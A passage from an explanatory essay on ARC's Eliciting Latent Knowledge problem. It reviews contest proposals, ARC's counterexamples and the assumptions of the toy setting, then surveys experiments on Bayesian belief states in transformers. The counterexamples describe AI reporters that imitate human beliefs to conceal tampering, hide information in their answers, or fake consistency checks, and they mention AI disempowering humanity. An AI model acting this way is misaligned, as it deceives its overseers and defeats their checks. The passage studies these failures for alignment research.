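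An intermediate model would avoid that computation. ARC imagines a human's net of size N, an intermediate model of size 2N and a predictor's net of size 10¹²N. If compute is proportional to size, running the intermediate model a million times takes 1/500,000 of the compute needed to run the predictor once. The counterexample works only if the intermediate model takes little compute and is still good enough to reveal the human's mistakes. That doesn't seem far-fetched for neural networks, since engineers often train small ones to imitate large ones. But Christiano and colleagues say their argument is far from conclusive, and that some other consistency check might still give direct translation a large advantage.

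### The 2022 prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked outsiders for better ideas in January and February 2022. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had published, but it didn't have to solve ELK. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. ARC's final results list 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 ARC had offered for an especially promising new idea.

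ARC had already considered most of the submitted approaches, and published counterexamples to families that covered about 90% of the submissions. One family rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's latent state and not just with the video. But a bad reporter can use the latent state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. These proposals earned only honourable mentions.

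The largest group of winning proposals rewarded the reporter for answers that help a second AI, for instance by letting it guess the predictor's internal values. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words. Limiting the possible answers prevents that, but the reporter can still hide information in its answers to questions that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Whether tampering occurred can be one of those questions.

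Another group proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and updating the reporter a little each time. The first reporter would be an honest one for a very simple predictor, and small updates might keep it honest. This fails if a predictor starts to model the world in a second way, such as in terms of gliders as well as cells. The reporter then needs a new translation all at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be simpler than learning that translation.

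Some entrants suggested training several reporters and keeping those that agree. ARC objects that this helps only if some of them are already direct translators, and human simulators may be the ones that agree. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues instead recommend training many reporters with different regularisers and distrusting a plan if *any* of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails will probably give the answer a human would give, so an alarm that no human would have raised deserves attention. This reasoning no longer holds if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another.

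### Continuous answers

Marks proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose a robber repeatedly puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes 1/512 of a second and fits between two frames of video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator says that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts but still there in the tenth. A regulariser could penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's latent state has barely changed.

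This works only if similar latent states describe similar situations. If the latent state records times and positions as numbers, the ninth and tenth attempts are probably close together. But the predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, and inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly, while a human simulator might change its answer less. The Alignment Research Center also considers having the predictor use a smoother representation, but the world itself can change abruptly. A slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

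We can always measure the distance between two sets of internal values in a neural network, but it is hard to show that a small distance means a small difference in the world.

### Changing the predictor's mind

Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to intervene on the predictor. The procedure is roughly:

1. Choose a question and a different answer, such as "What if the diamond had been gone at minute ten?"
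2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's latent state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the changed values.
4. Ask the reporter other questions, and have a human judge whether the answers fit together.

With a direct translator, the change would remove the diamond at minute ten, and the recomputed future would have no diamond at minute eleven either. With a human simulator, the smallest change might edit the video frames at minute ten. Nothing in the room depends on those frames, so the diamond would be back at minute eleven, which a human would find odd.

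The test is easiest to apply if each answer depends on a few fixed nodes, as it might in a simple Bayes net. But a predictor could keep a list of claims in an internal language, and where it stores a claim might depend on the order in which it added them. No fixed set of locations would then correspond to "the diamond is gone".

A reporter that can read any part of the latent state can also fake the intervention. ARC's bad reporter uses one fixed part of the latent state as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter acts as a human simulator. When the signal has been altered, the reporter interprets the alteration as a coded description of a hypothetical situation and answers as a human imagining that situation would. Altering the signal can be a much smaller change than moving the diamond, so the search in step 2 will select it, and the reporter's later answers will all be consistent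 with each other.

### What the counterexamples need

The contest rules also cover attempts to detect tampering directly. One idea was to look for plans that resemble visible tampering, since a plan that forges a clean video might need only a small change to forge an obviously impossible one. The Alignment Research Center gives the counterexample of an AI that first installs a device that will cut the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing action 34,279 would then shut the AI down without revealing any tampering. A less contrived example is an environment so chaotic that after a small early change, the AI would have to act differently later.

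The Alignment Research Center's contest announcement lists the features that make ELK seem particularly hard:

1. The direct translation between the two nets can be very complex, with no limit on how badly they mismatch.
2. The human's net is simpler than the predictor's, by any margin.
3. The predictor's net can be any size, and single nodes in the human's net depend on a constant fraction of it, so translation can take any amount of computation.
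4. The human simulator can easily do inference good enough to match the translator on any question a human questioner thinks of, though the designer of the training method might find harder ones.
5. A model can sometimes predict what people will believe before it knows the truth.
6. The predictor's net has a short description, which is simpler than the human's net by any margin.
7. For some plans, the predictor foresees tampering but people see nothing suspicious.
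8. After tampering, there may be no further action that reveals it.
9. Some undetectable tampering has nothing in common, in terms people can understand, with tampering they could detect.

The list of nine features has no separate entry for the low-compute intermediate model used in the consistency counterexample. A new proposal must work when all nine features are present, or show that some of them are impossible or can't occur together.

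The second and sixth features are compatible because they refer to different measures of complexity. In the Game of Life, the grid can have vastly more cells than the human has concepts, even though the game's rules fit in a few lines. The third feature is harder to find there, because whether a glider is at a given place depends on only a few cells. For the answer to depend on a constant fraction of the grid, the human's objects would have to grow with the grid.

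## Which assumptions does the toy setting build in?

ARC uses the Bayes net picture to rule out training methods, and for that purpose the picture only has to be possible. Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a *builder*, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a *breaker*, who looks for a world in which it would fail. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a method, such as training on questions that people can answer with confidence.
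2. The breaker describes a test case, such as a predictor and a human who reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder says what a good reporter would do there. In this case it would translate directly.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead, such as the human simulator.
5. The builder can object by asking for more detail, looking for inconsistencies, or arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

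If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another test case. If it fails, the builder has to find another method, but can often first improve the good reporter by borrowing ideas from the bad one.

The breaker's world can be very unlikely, as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible. For instance, the breaker may claim that people couldn't discover some fact about transistors in time. The builder can ask whether a given experiment would reveal it, and the breaker can keep answering no until the builder finds a contradiction. Neither side has to describe the whole world, since most facts don't affect the training. But they should be able to fill in any detail on request, as a mathematician can with an informal proof.

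These rules suit ARC's goal of finding a method that produces an honest reporter however the predictor works inside. A single exception is enough to show that a method falls short of this goal, but we can't infer from it how often the method would fail on real neural networks. ARC accepts this standard because it fears that a method that works for human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution.

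One commenter objected that researchers eventually have to say what kind of AI they are defending against, because otherwise someone can always imagine a model that defeats the proposal. The commenter expected no solution for an arbitrary AI, but thought there might be one for an AI built with a particular technique. The breaker can't imagine just any model, since the breaker's story must be consistent and the right answer must be clear. Still, the objection is a good reason not to treat a defeated method as useless, because a method that fails on some imaginable Bayes net might work on every neural network that anyone builds.

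### Why ARC chose a Bayes net

Christiano and colleagues expect a real predictor to be messy. It might rely on rough rules and correlations, use different models in different situations, or reason in ways nobody has thought of. They give three reasons for studying a Bayes net anyway:

- A messy predictor would probably still do something similar to inference in a Bayes net some of the time, so a solution would have to handle this as well as everything else.
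- It would be strange if a reporter worked for realistic predictors but failed in this simple case, where an honest way of answering is easy to describe.
- They see no reason why messiness would make honesty easier to train, and suspect that it would make it harder.

The last reason is weaker than the others. A real neural network could be messy and still use mostly human concepts, which ARC considers plausible. The translation might then be short because of the shared concepts, though the messiness itself wouldn't help.

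Cotra told a reader that Bayes nets aren't important to how ARC thinks about the problem or its solution. A solution would be a way of training a machine learning model, which could be a language model. ARC uses the Bayes net as one of several simple cases for checking proposals. In another, which ARC left out of the report, the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences and derives new ones by logic.

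Both reporters are easy to construct for that case too. Suppose the predictor's sentences include "the plan cuts cable 4" and "if cable 4 is cut, the camera repeats old footage". The predictor derives that the camera will repeat old footage and that the video will therefore show a diamond. A direct translator turns the sentence about old footage into "the feed is false". A human simulator takes only the sentence about the video, applies the human rule that things on camera are usually there, and infers that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues report that similar counterexamples applied to every simple case they tried. They say their arguments extend immediately to richer probabilistic models, but less obviously to models that don't use probabilities.

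Another reader pointed out that a solution for Bayes nets might fail in other cases, so Bayes nets can't be the worst case. ARC agreed that this could happen. If a builder found a method that handled Bayes nets, the breaker would add complications and the game would continue. Handling Bayes nets is therefore necessary for a method to succeed, but not sufficient.

The SmartVault also makes nine more specific assumptions. Some hide difficulties that a real system might have, while others add difficulties that it might lack:

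| Effect on the problem | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Mostly just simplify it | The predictor, planner and reporter are separate; all humans share one fixed Bayes net |
| Make it look harder | The predictor's net can be any size; tampering can be total and never come to light |
| Make it look easier | Labels contain no errors; the reporter must build its own model of humans; the predictor has no aims or learning process of its own; the predictor works out the world before the video; facts are values that a reporter can look up |

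### Separate parts and a single human

In the SmartVault, a predictor forecasts videos, a planner searches for plans and a reporter answers questions. Only the predictor has to understand the vault, so it is easy to say where the knowledge is. A realistic planner would also contain learned parts, such as a *value function*, which estimates how promising a situation is without following it to the end. The value function might learn that plans involving a certain cable tend to score well, and a reporter attached only to the predictor could miss this. Christiano and colleagues say they would want to solve ELK for each learned part, but they don't think this changes the basic problem.

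Some agents have no separate predictor at all. A *model-free* agent goes straight from observations to actions, so there is no predicted video to rate beforehand. Christiano and colleagues think the problem carries over almost word for word, and their general statement of ELK mentions neither a predictor nor a planner. It starts with any model trained by gradient descent and asks for a modified version that also answers questions. The modified version must meet these conditions:

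- Training and running it take about as much computation as before.
- It does about as well at the original task.
- It never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

The Alignment Research Center later argued similarly that a powerful predictive model could be part of a planning algorithm or a learned policy, and that in either case the AI might choose actions whose results only look good. Separating prediction from the choice of actions makes the example easier to follow, but it doesn't create the problem.

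The assumption that all humans share one Bayes net received more criticism. A reader called it a crucial premise and noted that the report defends the Bayes net as a model of the AI but not of people. Cotra's side replied, as with the predictor, that if the beings whose values we wanted to protect did reason with Bayes nets, we wouldn't want alignment to fail for them. The reader accepted the logic but remained wary of talking about concepts in a human's Bayes net without explaining why the net resembles a human mind.

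The toy setting assumes a single human net, so "what a human would believe" has one definite answer and the human simulator is one definite program. If instead one labeller understands locks, another understands camera software, and each labels only the cases they understand, the labels reflect their combined knowledge. A bad reporter can then imitate an imaginary person who knows both subjects, so ARC's counterexample still works, with a larger human net.

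The bigger risk is that a Bayes net leaves out something people can do that would help the builder. ARC said a builder could use such an ability in a proposal, and several of its own strategies do. For example, people can run experiments to learn facts that their current net doesn't contain. But ARC also guessed that if matching the two models is impossible in general, it is probably impossible even for humans who reason with Bayes nets. That guess gives some reason to treat the single human net as a simplification.

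### No limit on size or on tampering

Many of ARC's counterexamples let the breaker make the predictor's net as large as it likes. The breaker can then always choose a net big enough to make the direct translator longer than the human simulator. If the net's size were limited to less than that, a penalty on length would favour the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic network might become dangerous only at a larger size than a pure Bayes net would. In what they call a caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets with up to 10⁹ parameters might work for a messy AI with up to 10¹², because most of the messy AI's parameters wouldn't describe a single model of the world in which it does inference.

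This doesn't help ARC much, because it wants methods that keep working however far people scale up their models. But someone responsible for one particular system knows its size, so for them a counterexample that needs an enormous predictor is mainly a reason to find out at what size the translator becomes longer than the human simulator.

The assumption that tampering can stay hidden forever also helps the breaker. If every theft came to light within a year, labellers could wait a year before answering. This would be slow, but their beliefs about thefts would then match the truth, so a reporter that learned to predict those beliefs would answer correctly.

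ARC keeps the assumption because the disasters it has in mind might leave people no chance to correct their labels. Christiano and colleagues say that every counterexample to ELK can be traced to a situation where a powerful AI deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity.

Most real tampering might still leave evidence, especially if some sensors play no part in the planner's score. But an owner who uses those sensors to choose between designs will gradually weaken the test. Suppose an owner thinks it equally likely that 20% or 80% of possible designs tamper, and a spare sensor misses one tampering design in five. If the first design passes the test, there is a 17% chance that it tampers. If three designs fail and the fourth passes, the chance is 43%, because the failures make it more likely that tampering is common. Commenters disagreed about how quickly such a test loses its value.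 One thought that a safety team should treat it as a last line of defence that it never expects to need.

A still more powerful thief could run the owner's AI, look at the reporter's answer and do the opposite, stealing the diamond only when the reporter says it will be safe. No definite forecast can then be right. But ELK only requires the reporter to say what the predictor knows, so this isn't necessarily a failure of ELK. If the predictor can't tell what the thief will do, an honest reporter can say so.

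### Perfect labels

ARC mostly assumes that labellers never make mistakes. Predictable mistakes would favour the human simulator, but ones that neither reporter can predict would make no difference.

The formula for the training loss shows how many mistakes a method can tolerate. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a fraction *e* of the labels contain predictable mistakes. If the direct translator is otherwise perfect, its total loss is *e* + λ × (its penalty). The human simulator copies the mistakes, so its total loss is just λ × (its penalty). The translator wins only if

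λ × (simulator's penalty − translator's penalty) > e

With λ = 0.1 and a difference of 0.02 between the penalties, the method tolerates fewer than two predictable mistakes per thousand labels. If the simulator has the smaller penalty, even perfect labels don't help. Christiano and colleagues therefore study the penalty first, arguing that a method that reliably favoured honesty with perfect labels would also tolerate a few errors.

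They suggest several ways to stay below that number:

- Penalise an answer only if a human is confident that another answer is better. This removes many arbitrary judgements from the data.
- Train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong, and leave out cases where the labeller then becomes unsure.
- Use fewer labels. If 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will usually leave no errors at all.
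- Find the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter, then check them again or discard them.

Some of these have problems of their own. Sharing parts with the predictor may let a reporter learn from fewer examples, but it may also make it easier for the reporter to imitate people. If ARC needed a billion labels without a mistake, the error rate would have to be around one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues don't consider that level of confidence extraordinary if a critic points out possible mistakes, but this seems optimistic for a large labelling project.

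Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* made label quality more central. He expected trouble with sufficiently powerful AI because the best possible way to predict a person's labels will always involve modelling that person. ARC sees this as the same underlying problem but has a different view of which part to work on first.

### A model of humans, ready to use

ARC usually assumes that the human simulator has to build its own model of how people think. But a predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them already needs a model of people. Christiano and colleagues think the reporter will almost inevitably reuse that model if it is trained jointly with the predictor.

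Penalties on size are less effective if the simulator can find and use a model inside the predictor. In the earlier Game of Life calculation, the human's model took 50,000 bits, so a patternless object had to be 224 cells wide and high to make the translator longer than the simulator. If the simulator needed only 500 bits to find and use the predictor's model, an object 23 cells wide and high would be enough.

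Some earlier discussions, including one by Christiano, treated reuse as the main danger. ARC now prefers to start with a reporter that models people independently, because preventing reuse might not stop it. This counterexample is also more general, since it works even if the predictor's world contains no people.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that the predictor's model of people could instead help the builder. They are as sceptical of this in general as they are in the case of the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. They expect attempts to exploit the shared model to lead back to the case without any people.

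### A predictor that learns and plans

ARC's predictor only does inference. A trained model could also be a *learned optimiser*, which carries out its own search or learning process. Inference is already a kind of search, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect ordinary logical reasoning to require a new approach. They are more concerned about models that create new knowledge while they run.

Suppose the predictor sees an unfamiliar lock and trains a small model of it while processing the clip. The model it trains on Monday might use variable 3 to record whether the bolt is open, and the one it trains on Tuesday might use variable 7, so no fixed translation works for both. The reporter would have to solve a small version of ELK for each clip by training an inner reporter for the new model. The danger is that it would train the inner reporter to answer as a human would. ARC calls a reporter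 that does this a *meta-human-simulator*. The extra computation needn't be a serious obstacle, because a predictor that solves one learning problem per clip can probably solve another.

The predictor might also make plans. ARC imagines a predictor that uses its model of the world to choose what to write on a scratchpad so that it will reach a good forecast. It could then have knowledge both in that model and in any algorithm it runs on the scratchpad. Such a predictor might be able to recognise that a question could never have appeared in training. If it was choosing its answers to get a low training loss, its answer to that question could be badly wrong.

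ARC has some tentative ideas for these cases. People could learn to find the inner model and apply ELK to it directly. They could also ask for evidence with each answer, such as evidence that it came from the fastest function that answers many other questions well. A good training method might also lead the inner process to use the same method without extra help. Christiano and colleagues are sceptical of this for a predictor that plans.

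"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets learned optimisers aside because it is hard to say what an inner process should do before anyone has solved the simpler case. It is also wary of research that assumes one of these two problems is solved in order to study the other, since work on either one could miss important difficulties. It predicts that its practical suggestions for ELK would almost certainly fail for large enough models that contained learned optimisers. Of the nine assumptions, the absence of learned optimisers probably does the most to make the problem look easier.

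### The world first, then the video

The SmartVault's predictor first infers what is happening in the vault and then produces a video, so the reporter has an obvious place to look. Christiano and colleagues note that a real model need not separate these steps, and a predictor can sometimes save computation by not modeling part of the world.

The small vault shows how. For the exotic plan, there is a 95% chance of a false feed, and a false feed always shows a diamond. A predictor could therefore work out the state of the feed first, and ask where the diamond is only if the feed is genuine. The chance of a clean video would be

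0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9525

This is exactly what the full Bayes net would forecast. But in 95% of cases, the predictor would never compute whether the diamond was still there. An honest reporter could say that the feed was false, but the predictor would have no answer about the diamond for it to translate.

One of ARC's informal criteria for knowledge is that the forecast does better because the fact is true than it would if the fact were false. When the feed is false, the forecast does equally well wherever the diamond is, so a wrong answer about the diamond may not count as a failure of ELK. The owner could still ask about the feed and reject the plan, but only if someone thinks to ask and the predictor represents the feed in a way that a reporter can translate.

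### Facts that a reporter can look up

Even if the predictor works out where the diamond is, the reporter still has to find the value that represents this. *Two challenges for ELK* suggests that the predictor might also represent things it doesn't believe. To forecast a robbery, it might track what the thief, the guard and other observers think is happening. A very well-informed observer's beliefs would match the predictor's own on nearly all the training questions. A reporter could learn to read those beliefs instead, making it neither a direct translator nor a simulator of the labellers. It would then give wrong answers whenever the observer was fooled.

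The predictor may also have several parts that give different answers, with its belief depending on all of them. *Two challenges for ELK* compares reading only one part to judging the opinion of the US Senate by asking only Joe Manchin, who often had the deciding vote in an evenly divided chamber. Suppose five parts of a predictor vote on whether the diamond is safe. In training, two always vote yes and two always vote no, so the fifth decides every case, and a reporter that reads only the fifth part is always right. If an exotic plan changes one of the yes votes to no, the majority vote may be no while the fifth part still votes yes.

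Some beliefs may not be stored anywhere as separate values. A predictor might record only the objects that have moved, so that the absence of a record for the diamond means it is still on the pedestal. The reporter would have to make this inference without guessing at things it could have read from the predictor, like the student in *Two challenges for ELK* who skips several chapters of a novel and writes a book report by guessing what happened in them. A penalty on computation could encourage such guessing, because reading a few easy values and guessing the rest takes less computation.

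ARC's criteria help explain why these reporters are wrong. The guard's belief tracks the diamond only while nobody fools the guard, whereas the predictor's own belief should track it more reliably. But Christiano and colleagues say they don't know how to test their criteria in an arbitrary model. So choosing the right value is a further problem that would remain even if training had ruled out the human simulator.

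The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) later work relies less on finding a stored answer and more on explaining why a model behaves as it does, but a former ARC researcher acknowledges in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that it is always a little unclear what counts as a good enough explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* responds that earlier public accounts of ARC's work, including a critical one, leave out much of what ARC now considers central. ARC's current plan begins with monitoring a neural network during training to detect structure as it forms. Researchers wouldn't have to assume that the finished network keeps its beliefs in a readable list, but they would still need to recognise the structure that matters. Experiments can test whether trained networks store facts about the world as readable values.

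## Do trained neural networks reason in anything like a Bayes net?

Small neural networks trained on sequences from a simple random process calculate approximately the probabilities a Bayes net would give, and researchers can read those probabilities from the networks' internal values. The evidence from larger networks and ordinary text is weaker. There is also little reason to assume that a network's variables will always be ones people use.

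Nobody can write down a Bayes net for English or for a real vault, so most experiments start with an invented process. Researchers train a network to predict the process's output, use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each of the process's hidden states, and look for those probabilities in the network.

Nearly all of these networks are *transformers*, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes a sequence of *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or arbitrary symbols, and gives a probability for each possible next token. At every position it has a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. A reporter for a transformer would probably read the residual stream.

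### Learning a Bayes net in pieces

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trained language models on samples from Bayes nets. Each net had 100 yes-or-no variables joined by random arrows. They chose ten nets in which some distant variables strongly predicted each other, and trained a transformer on a million samples from each. A sample usually included only a small cluster of neighbouring variables, and 25 pairs of distant variables never appeared together.

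A model could estimate one variable from another with a typical error of about 0.06 if the two had appeared together in training. For pairs that had never appeared together, its estimates were significantly better if it first wrote out values for some of the variables in between. The model chose these variables itself, and 70% of the time they captured all the influence one variable had on the other. Models trained on clusters of unrelated variables did much worse, and mostly just gave how often the variable was true overall.

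Writing out the steps helps because it lets a model combine two things it has learned separately:

P(C | A) = Σ_b P(C | B = b) × P(B = b | A)

Suppose a plan opens a relay with probability 0.9, and an open relay makes the camera feed false with probability 0.8, while a closed one never does. A model can learn both numbers without multiplying them to get 0.72. A reporter that only looked up stored values would then find 0.9 and 0.8, but not the probability that the feed will be false. A predictor that correctly forecasts the false feed must have combined the two numbers, but it may not have combined probabilities for facts that don't affect the video.

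### One experiment in full

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for exact probabilities inside a network. They used *hidden Markov models*, which are Bayes nets shaped like a chain. A hidden state changes at each step and emits a token, and an observer sees only the tokens. The observer's *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

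Their simplest illustration is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the process started has these beliefs:

| Tokens seen | "0 comes next" | "1 comes next" | "Random bit comes next" | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

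To get the second row, note that a 0 could have come from the "0 comes next" state, which always emits one, or from the random state, which emits one half the time. Their shares are 1/3 and 1/6, or 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. The process has since moved on a step, so these become the probabilities of "1 comes next" and "0 comes next". In general, the update after token *x* is

new belief = b Tˣ / (sum of the entries of b Tˣ)

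where b is the row of current probabilities and the table Tˣ gives the chance of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state.

A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next token. The first, third and fourth rows all give a 50% chance that the next token is a 0, but the observer must have seen "0, 1" to know that the token after next will be a 0.

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. Its possible belief states form an intricate fractal pattern when plotted in a triangle, which makes an accidental match unlikely. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next token, and then:

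1. They ran every possible input through it and recorded the 64 numbers in the final residual stream at each position.
2. They calculated the exact belief state for each of those positions.
3. They used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that made Wa + c as close as possible to the belief state, where a is the list of 64 numbers.
4. As a check, they fitted the weights on 20% of the data and tested them on the other 80%.

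The fractal appeared in the results, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, which corresponds to an error of roughly 0.02 in a probability. Shuffling the belief states so that each was paired with the wrong input made the fitted points collapse to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, the belief state can be worked out from the next-token probabilities, so the network might have stored only those probabilities. A test on a second process ruled this out. That process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both, and many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for next-token predictions. (R² measures how much of the variation a fit explains, and 1 is perfect.) The beliefs were spread over several layers, none of which contained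 them all.

This is encouraging for a direct translator, since a simple linear map could read the hidden states. But Shai and colleagues had to know the exact beliefs in order to fit that map, and nobody has such labels for a plan that people can't understand.

The theory behind the experiment also predicts that the network will represent only distinctions that affect future tokens. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and the network should represent the states of a minimal one. If the small vault's feed will stay false forever, a minimal model therefore need not record where the diamond is, though a real network still might.

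### Is the computation Bayesian?

Finding the right beliefs in a network doesn't show how the network calculated them, and Shai and colleagues did not test how it did. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer. They found that the heads carry out a partial form of Bayesian updating that works on many positions in parallel, as the transformer's design requires.

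Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, made memorisation practically impossible by giving their network a new hidden Markov model for every sequence. Each model had five hidden states and five symbols, and its description came at the start of the sequence. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters (adjustable values) matched the exact uncertainty about the next symbol to within 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length. The error rose smoothly to 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. In a smaller training comparison between designs, the transformer's error was 0.049 bits, while a network of similar size without attention or memory was off by about 0.4 bits.

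These figures compare the amount of uncertainty in the output, which can match even if the forecast is wrong. A forecast that the diamond is safe with probability 90% has the same uncertainty as one that puts it at 10%. So Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full forecasts, which agreed closely. But a correct forecast doesn't show where a reporter can find the hidden state.

*Learning Source Structure* (2026) also points out that good average performance does not show that a network is Bayesian. It reviews earlier work that found language models violating a condition that Bayesian prediction must satisfy. Roughly, if the order of the examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian should not expect its forecast to drift in a particular direction as more examples arrive.

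Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) came closest to ARC's picture in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. Each of their Bayes nets has one parent with arrows to two children. All three variables are either plus or minus, and each child independently has the parent's value with probability *p*. They trained 45 transformers, with only 4,051 parameters each, on three such nets with *p* equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The tokens for the three variables came in random order. For one of the nets, training never included predicting the parent after both children, but the models still predicted it far better than chance.

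With *p* = 0.8, if one child is known to be plus, the parent is plus with probability 80%. If two children are plus, the probability rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, and if they disagree, it is 50%. The models' forecasts followed this pattern, although in the net with the missing cases, their forecasts for two agreeing children were too close to 50%.

The models' internal belief was only positive, negative or neutral, and had the same value after one plus child as after two. A later step rescaled it according to how many children the model had seen. A reporter that read only this belief could report the direction of the evidence but could not distinguish a probability of 80% from one of 94%.

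The models used the belief. When Mohammadpour and Franke changed it directly, the forecasts for the parent and the unseen child moved together as Bayes' rule requires. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the parent was one of the tokens in the training data, whereas the SmartVault's predictor is never given a token that means "the diamond is safe".

As with fire and smoke, we can't tell from the data which way the arrows point, because a chain from one child through the parent to the other can produce exactly the same probabilities.

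### Are there separate nodes?

A network could encode all the information in a Bayes net without anything like separate nodes, by storing one probability for every combination of hidden values. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers do this by training them on the outputs of five hidden processes running at once. They combined the five outputs into a single token with 432 possible values, so nothing in the data marked which part came from which process.

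Each process has a belief state that varies in two dimensions, so storing the five beliefs separately takes 10 dimensions, while storing all the combinations takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. In the trained network, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the residual stream, whereas storing the combinations would have required 135 to capture the same share. The five beliefs also lay in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes it easier to read or change one without disturbing the others.

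The network also separated the processes when each one depended on those before it in a chain. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to two processes that influence each other and reports an R² of at least 0.992 for reading the beliefs about each one.

Separate storage loses information if the variables are correlated. Shai and colleagues created such correlations by replacing some tokens with random ones. The network still stored the beliefs separately at first, even though this made its predictions worse. It used more dimensions only later in training, and mainly when there was a lot of noise.

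In the small vault, after a clean video on the exotic plan, the correct probabilities are 5.2% that the diamond is in the vault and 99.7% that the feed is false. A network that stored these separately could get both right but still make a mistake when asked how likely the diamond was to be there *if the feed was genuine*. The stored numbers would again give 5.2%, but the right answer is 100%, because a genuine feed shows a diamond only if there is one.

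### Language models and ordinary text

The networks discussed so far learned from artificial data and had at most a few million parameters. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six existing language models, the largest with nine billion parameters. They gave each language model sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The language model had to work out the process from the sequence itself.

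The predictions stopped improving after about 5,000 to 10,000 letters. A linear map fitted on 1,000 later positions and tested on 4,000 others recovered the belief states. The best R² for each combination of process and model was between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the internal belief with a different one moved the model's predictions towards those the new belief implied, but replacing it with a random belief did not have this effect.

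These results warrant caution, partly because Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well. For most types of process, the map also scored surprisingly well on sequences with little or no long-range structure. The models may have stored other features from which one can calculate the beliefs. It is also unclear whether the extra information affects predictions beyond the next token.

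In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) found a much weaker signal in text that looks like ordinary English. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea nudged its internal values in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on about 102 million tokens of this text.

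A linear map could read the new model's belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49 and identify the right direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. A comparison model trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere on the ring still reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the score therefore seems to come from learning how each direction affects the text, and less from learning how the directions follow one another.

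Hidden variables that nobody planted are even harder to find. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might encode a probability distribution. In five of the 13 candidates, the whole distribution predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also stood out when Levinson changed its value and checked the effect on the text, scoring 0.419 against 0.358 for the best of three random groups. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

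Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, who also tested the small Bayesian transformers, published a sequel, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025). They found a direction in the internal values of six families of language models that tracks how uncertain the next-token prediction is. When they removed or disturbed this direction in a model with 410 million parameters, the model's Bayesian-like behaviour did not get worse in proportion. A value can therefore track something accurately even if the model doesn't depend on it. A good correlation may not be enough to show knowledge by ARC's criteria, which require the tracking to help explain why the model predicts well.

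### Does good performance require a model of the world?

A network might also do well without any unified model, by using a large collection of rules of thumb. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent can't do this if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. For each goal, the agent must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

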